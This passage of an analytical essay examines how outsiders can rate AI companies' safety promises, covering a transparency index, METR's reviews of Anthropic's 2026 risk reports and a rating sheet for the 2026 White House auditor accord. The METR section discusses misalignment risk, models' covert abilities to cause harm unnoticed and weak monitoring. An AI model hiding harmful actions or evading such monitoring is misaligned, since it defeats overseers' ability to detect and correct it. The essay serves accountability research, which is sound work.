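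Answering earns some credit directly because it is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. Suppose a reviewer weights the ten equally and gives an A for answering and an F for not answering. Answering then adds 4.0 ÷ 10 = 0.4 points in that domain and 0.4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07 points overall. That is more than Anthropic needed to reach a B-, and enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart. The credit is defensible, since answering in public is a form of openness. But the indicator records only whether a company submitted a response, so a company that skips the awkward questions can get the same credit as one that answers them all.

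In 2024, MIT Technology Review also questioned the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, published its requests to companies along with their replies. This is good practice because readers can compare each question with the answer and see what the company did not address.

### Why the institute goes ahead anyway

The index's main weakness is that the institute, by its own account, "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and must assume that official reports are truthful. The institute calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. It also concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

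It therefore built the index around what outsiders can see. It chose indicators on which public evidence shows real differences between companies, and left out some important practices, such as spending on the security of model weights, because there is almost no public evidence about them. It uses the survey to fill gaps in the public record and draws on investigative journalism for practices that companies have not disclosed. The Summer 2025 edition advised readers to treat the results as "one input among many".

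The institute also wants to change what companies do, and argues that making their practices visible and comparable gives them a stronger incentive to develop AI responsibly. There is some sign that this works. In Summer 2025 only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute urged Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic has since published a whistleblowing policy for reports about violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. New laws and pressure from staff could also explain Anthropic's decision, so the index deserves at most part of the credit.

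The evidence sheets are more useful than the grades for judging whether a company has met a testing commitment. They list the model, the testers and the source of each claim in one place, and a rater can apply a stricter standard to them than the reviewers did. If that standard required confirmation from someone other than the company, most of the survey answers on outside testing would count only as leads to follow up.

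### Whether the index punishes candor

In response to the question on timing, OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 after staff were already using it widely. The institute cited this answer as evidence of a gap in risk assessment and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread. Anthropic and Google DeepMind left the question blank, and neither received that recommendation.

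The same thing happened with a question on warning the authorities. OpenAI answered that it has no written policy on notifying anyone outside the company when a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk, and the institute recommended that it commit to notifying the authorities. Anthropic and Meta left that question blank too, and the institute made no such recommendation to either company.

Despite these answers, OpenAI still led in risk assessment, and the reviewers praised the breadth of its outside testing. In the winter survey, Z.ai reported tests by a Chinese government academy on "general safety issues" and got a D+ for risk assessment. In 2026 it admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing and got an F, the same grade as three companies that had published nothing on the subject. The admission may have lowered its grade, but Z.ai also gave no details of its own safety tests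 on its newest model, GLM-5, and that alone could explain the F.

Across a whole domain, then, saying nothing seems to lower a company's grade more than admitting a weakness. On a single question, the opposite can be true. Suppose a reviewer gives 4 points for a practice that a company reports and 0 for one that it admits it lacks. If a company leaves the question blank, the reviewer guesses a 30 percent chance that it follows the practice and gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. A company that lacks the practice therefore scores 1.2 points more by leaving the question blank than by admitting it.

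Reviewers could safely score a blank as a "no" if every company reasoned this way, because only those without the practice would leave blanks. But a blank may also reflect a confidentiality agreement or a legal department's veto, so scoring blanks as zero, as Wang and colleagues did with missing evidence, would be harsh on some companies. A milder remedy is to print the number of questions each company answered next to its grade. For outside testing, readers would see that Anthropic's C+ came with two answers out of eight and OpenAI's with all eight.

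## METR's reviews of Anthropic, 2026: the public record compared with internal evidence

Outsiders can rarely compare a company's published safety report with what the company knows internally. In 2026, METR did this for Anthropic by reading a private version of the company's August risk report and then examining internal data for eleven weeks. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low but thought the evidence for this was weak. On two points, the public report gave a better impression than the private evidence supported.

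### Who METR is and what it could see

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. Donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AISI, provide most of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though the companies give it extensive free access to their models. METR reports on its *Updates* page that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need fees from the companies it reviews.

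Its two main reviews that autumn had very different terms:

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment section of the August risk report | How fast Anthropic's AI research is accelerating |
| Material | The internal version of the report | Internal data, about fifteen interviews and the private report |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
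| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's document. They made minor changes in response to the company's comments but did not change any conclusions.

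METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the November assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training, computing power and headcount, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

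On 15 October, while this work was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave up any veto over their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require some redactions.

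Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it could have blocked the whole document, but it removed a great deal from the November assessment, for which METR had better access. This is probably because the October review mostly gave opinions on a report, while the November assessment drew on data that competitors would like to have. A rater therefore can't tell from a reviewer's contractual rights how much evidence will reach the public.

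### October: agreement that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of July, including one used only internally. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the 186-page report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic supports this rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities (the skill to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

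METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. Jurkovic and co-authors called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic, that the model's abilities are limited, may not apply to the next model. Alignment training and safeguards might still work on a stronger model, but limited ability would no longer offer protection. Anthropic also lists, among the report's limitations, the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes. A rater who recorded only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss that the agreement depends on limited ability.

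Anthropic also left some examples out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples can be reasonable, since details about weak monitoring could help someone evade it. But a reader of the public report would still get too favorable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by saying in general terms that the missing examples were less reassuring than the published ones.

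### A correct conclusion with inadequate proof

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Trackers make the same mistake when they count a company's silence as a "no", though in this case the mistake probably helped Anthropic.

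METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

| Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February: very low risk from automated research | Agrees | Inadequate to establish it |
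| August: low risk from misalignment | Agrees, as a best guess | "Far from adequate" to rule out misalignment |
| August: low risk from automated research | Agrees | Public report understates the acceleration |

Three agreements out of three do not show that Anthropic's judgment is reliable. If the risk was low each time, a process that always found low risk would also have been right each time. Checking reliability requires asking whether a risk report would have reached a different conclusion if the risk had been high.

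Suppose a rater starts out 80 percent sure that the risk is low, and that a company reports "low" in 95 percent of cases where that is true. If its methods are good, it also reports "low" in 5 percent of cases where the risk is high. If they are poor, it does so in 60 percent of those cases. These figures are invented, but they show how much the methods matter:

- Good methods: 0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 99 percent
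- Poor methods: 0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60) ≈ 86 percent

The poor report's conclusion is probably right too, but the report has hardly changed the rater's initial 80 percent confidence in it. A tracker should therefore record the conclusion and the evidence for it separately. A weak risk assessment may satisfy a promise only to publish one, but it does not satisfy a promise to show that the company's risks are acceptably low, even if its conclusion happens to be correct.

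### November: "not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's second subject was the speed of Anthropic's research. If AI does more of the work of building better AI, progress could become too fast for people to test each model properly. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for this.

In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

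According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

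In its separate assessment of October's pace, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and its team did not all agree. Part of the evidence is public. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress.

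These October figures do not by themselves prove the August sentence wrong. Anthropic was writing about the speed-up from AI in July, while METR was measuring the total speed-up three months later, including from causes such as hiring. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8, still below two. The private version of the report is better evidence that the public one understated the acceleration, because in it Anthropic admitted a possibility that the public wording appeared to exclude.

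A rater asking whether the July models had crossed the threshold should answer "cannot be determined". There is more evidence for the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading her colleagues' assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

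### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

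Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research.

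The argument has some force. If the concern is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing instructions for speeding it up would make things worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which reason explains a given redaction.

### Which way the public record erred

On both monitoring and acceleration, the public version was more reassuring than the private evidence. For a safety rating, understating acceleration helped Anthropic, because faster research brings the company closer to a threshold in its own policy. It may not have helped in other ways, since a company preparing to sell shares might prefer to look fast.

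Two differences in one report are too few to show how large the error usually is. There is still reason to expect errors that favor the company, since it decides what to leave out and knows how the result will look. Anthropic did publish some unfavorable findings, including the higher rating for misalignment. A sensible rater would assume that a company's public account of its own safety is probably somewhat too favorable, but would not deduct a fixed number of points.

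### Why Anthropic can't stand for other companies

METR's list of publications has five reviews of a company's own risk report, all of them about Anthropic. Other companies have allowed some access. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and in October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research reported on three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR's list has no review of internal evidence at xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or Alibaba.

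The gap between public and private evidence may be wider at companies that have never invited a review, because a company with something to hide has more reason to refuse one. But Anthropic publishes far more than most companies, which gives a reviewer more statements to correct. A company that publishes two vague pages may make no false statements and still tell readers almost nothing. Raters therefore can't subtract the error METR found at Anthropic from other companies' scores. Nor should they rate Anthropic below a company whose reports nobody has checked just because METR found faults in Anthropic's.

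### What readers must take on trust from METR

METR's assessment has a milder form of the weakness it found in Anthropic's reports. The public benchmark analysis is consistent with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, and the team's judgment of "about twice" also relied on evidence that readers can't see. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another reviewer might therefore have reached a different figure from the same data.

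Readers also have to trust that METR's relationship with Anthropic did not affect its judgment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal connections to the company. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also introduced the idea behind safety frameworks, including the kind of policy it now helps to assess.

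METR published several conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some evidence that its reviews weren't too lenient. It doesn't seem to have been looking for an alarming result either. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who works at METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access to the next set of data.

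A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's judgment without making the data public. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, but has not announced that either will repeat METR's analysis. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would let someone check the redacted evidence without the company's permission.

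## The White House accord of 2026: setting the test before the deadline

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. As of early December, it is too soon to rate any of them, but a rater can use the remaining weeks to write down what would count as keeping the promise. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, were still developing their detailed criteria while they scored the 2023 commitments.

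### What the companies signed

President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Trump published the two-page document on Truth Social, his social network. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

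1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
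4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

Much of the accord is as vague as the 2023 commitments, but it is more specific about who should check a company's work. It sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Sources disagree about the name of one signatory. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia are on every list, but Elon Musk's company appears as xAI in the reports by Mascellino and Duball, and as SpaceXAI in Martinez (2026), *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*. By December it was SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All three names probably refer to the same AI business, since Musk signed for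 it. The difference matters for the fourth layer because a rater has to know whose board should set up the committee.

### The dates added in December

The accord set no deadlines. The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening in a statement on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. The table follows Stan's (2026) report on that statement, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

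| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company discloses |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only what the company or auditor discloses |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the announcement exists |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only what the company discloses |
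| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | Very little, since the promise is only to "aim" |

The roadmap will be the easiest item to rate, because companies promised to announce it and can do everything else on the list in private. If a company hasn't announced a roadmap by 1 January, it has missed the deadline.

News reports differ on how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" and says the board committees themselves are due by 31 January. He adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". A rater should use the wording of the White House statement and ask each company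 to confirm it, since it was the government that published the dates.

The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31, fully meet its December commitment, and not receive the first finding for another year.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Desai warns that because the accord does not define independence, two developers could fulfill the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, follow defined criteria, and have someone else review the quality of their assessments.

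A more detailed list appeared 11 days before the signing, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under its conditions, AI companies may not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do similar work. They can publish their findings, subject to redactions for reasons such as security and intellectual property. Because the letter predates the accord, nobody could have written it to suit a particular company's choice of auditor. However, some signatories work for evaluators, which would benefit from such terms. The conditions also go well beyond what the companies promised.

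A rater should settle in advance whether an unpaid evaluator counts as "hired." In October, Anthropic mentioned the accord when it named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators, and METR takes no money from AI companies. The accord refers to an "auditor or evaluator" and does not mention a fee, so an unpaid engagement should count.

Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Payment alone should not disqualify an auditor, since companies normally pay the firms that audit their accounts. But Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so a rater should check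 whether it has other significant business with Anthropic. Because the partnership predates the accord by 11 days, it can't be evidence that the accord changed anything, though it could still satisfy the promise.

In September, Musk called for AI companies to test each other's models before release, as Rubio-Licht reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). A rival is external, but it might gain from a bad result, or go easy on a company that will soon test the rival's models. The sheet below therefore does not count rivals as independent.

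### A rating sheet for the auditor promise

The promise combines the accord with the December statement, which is fair because the statement sets dates for the accord's commitments. By 31 December, each company should have hired an independent outside auditor to assess whether its controls work.

| Item | What counts as "yes" | Role in the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Named firm | The company or the auditor gives the name | Needed as proof |
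| Signed engagement | The two sides signed by 31 December | Required |
| Scope | The work covers controls in training and deployment, for all the risks in the accord | Required |
| Access to unreleased models | The auditor can examine them and the controls on them | Required, because the controls apply during training |
| Who pays | Pay does not depend on the findings, and the auditor has no other significant business with the company | Required, because the auditor must be independent |
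| Published opinion | The auditor's conclusion is public, or will be | Recorded but not counted, because nobody promised it |

The rater fills in the sheet on 1 February 2027, which gives companies a month to publish evidence. A company's own statement is enough for the auditor's name and the signing date, because the auditor could publicly contradict it. For the other terms, the rater needs the contract or a description from the auditor.

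- Met: the answer to each of the first five items is "yes".
- Partly met: the company signed by the deadline, but its arrangement clearly fails on scope, access or payment. A contract signed in January also counts as partly met, because the company did what it promised, but late.
- Not met: the company admits that it had signed nothing by 31 January, or its "auditor" turns out to be part of the company.
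- Cannot be determined: the evidence does not establish whether there is a contract, or leaves a required term unknown. If the contract is certain and only its terms are unknown, the entry adds "at least partly met".

The one-month allowance for late contracts is arbitrary, and two weeks would be just as defensible. The allowance is fair as long as the rater sets it before knowing who will need it.

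Here are three invented outcomes:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named firm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signed by 31 December | Yes | Yes | Company's word only |
| Scope | All controls | Cyberattack controls only | Unknown |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Who pays | The company, a fixed fee | The company, which also paid the firm to design the controls | Unknown |
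| Published opinion | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Verdict | Met | Partly met | Cannot be determined |

Company A gets the best verdict even though the public will learn nothing from its auditor. The fault lies with the promise, which doesn't require a published opinion, and a tracker can print "no published opinion" next to the verdict. Company B's report covers only part of the controls and comes from the firm that designed them, though having a favorable report to show may make B look more open than A. Company C says it has engaged "a leading independent firm" and cites confidentiality, so the public can't tell how good its auditor is or whether it has hired one.

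### Choosing the criteria afterward

Suppose the rater had waited until February to decide which of the six items to require. The rule could require any one item or any combination of items, so there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible rules. Company A has five of the six items, so it passes 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of those rules and fails 32. Company B has three items, so it passes 2³ − 1 = 7.

Many of the 63 rules would be silly, but several are easy to defend. A critic of Company A can argue that an audit shouldn't count if nobody is allowed to read it. A supporter of Company B can point to a named firm, a signed contract and a published report. Both can be honest, because people who already know the result tend to be more convinced by criteria that fit their opinion of the company. This is also why medical researchers register the main outcome they will measure before a trial starts.

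Companies can also influence the choice of test. A company's announcement will emphasize what its arrangement includes, and a rater who starts from the announcement may build the test around those features.

Criteria fixed in advance can still be bad ones. A company that has seen the sheet can hire a weak auditor that satisfies every line. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned, before the accord, that outside evaluations could end up as a "checkbox exercise", Rubio-Licht reported. The sheet might also require methods that no longer work, since AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

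Rigid criteria can also penalize a good arrangement that nobody foresaw. Suppose a company hires three specialist firms, one each for cyber, biological and chemical risks. No single firm covers the full scope, so a literal reading of the sheet gives "partly met". Yet the AI Evaluator Forum recommends using several evaluators with different expertise. The rater should be able to amend the sheet in such a case, but should date and explain the change, apply it to all six companies, and also publish the verdict under the old wording.

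### The Dumfries House Principles

Several of the same companies signed another set of promises that December, the ten Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reported that the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted them. Under the principles, developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control. It is unclear whether the principles are binding.

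A sheet like the one above would not work for promises worded this way, because they name no specific action or date. A rater would have to decide how honest a model must be, and by when. Evidence that a company lost control of a model, for instance, could count against it, but no amount of evidence would prove that a model was "safe by design". The best entry is "no ratable commitment", as for Bletchley.

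Of the two, only the accord can be rated, and only in part. It promises that models will not hack into systems in unintended ways, which no company can guarantee. Even the auditor promise had no deadline until 3 December. In August, the administration finalized a third voluntary document, a framework for testing frontier models. It had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not rate it.

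### The argument over voluntary terms

Supporters of the accord prefer cooperation to regulation. The vice president praised that approach on the day of the signing, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it leaves questions unanswered. That article, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, uses another name for the accord.

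Speed is a good argument for voluntary terms. The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, while Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation. Duball reported that the Speaker of the House considered the ideas in an earlier House report on AI "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology. A law could become outdated just as quickly. Trump's argument that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily supports the accord less well, because the accord's third layer depends on outsiders examining them.

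The accord leaves it to a company's own staff and board to act on what an auditor finds, and critics object that nobody can make the company do so. Bogen argued that outside testers can't change companies' behavior without other tools, such as requiring companies to fix the faults testers find. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warned that treating voluntary rules as permanent could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

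The case for voluntary terms is strongest on how to audit a model, because there are no settled standards for a law to adopt. It is weaker on disclosure, because a law could require companies to name their auditor and publish the scope of its work without prescribing how to test. A rater would then know whether Company C had hired an auditor.
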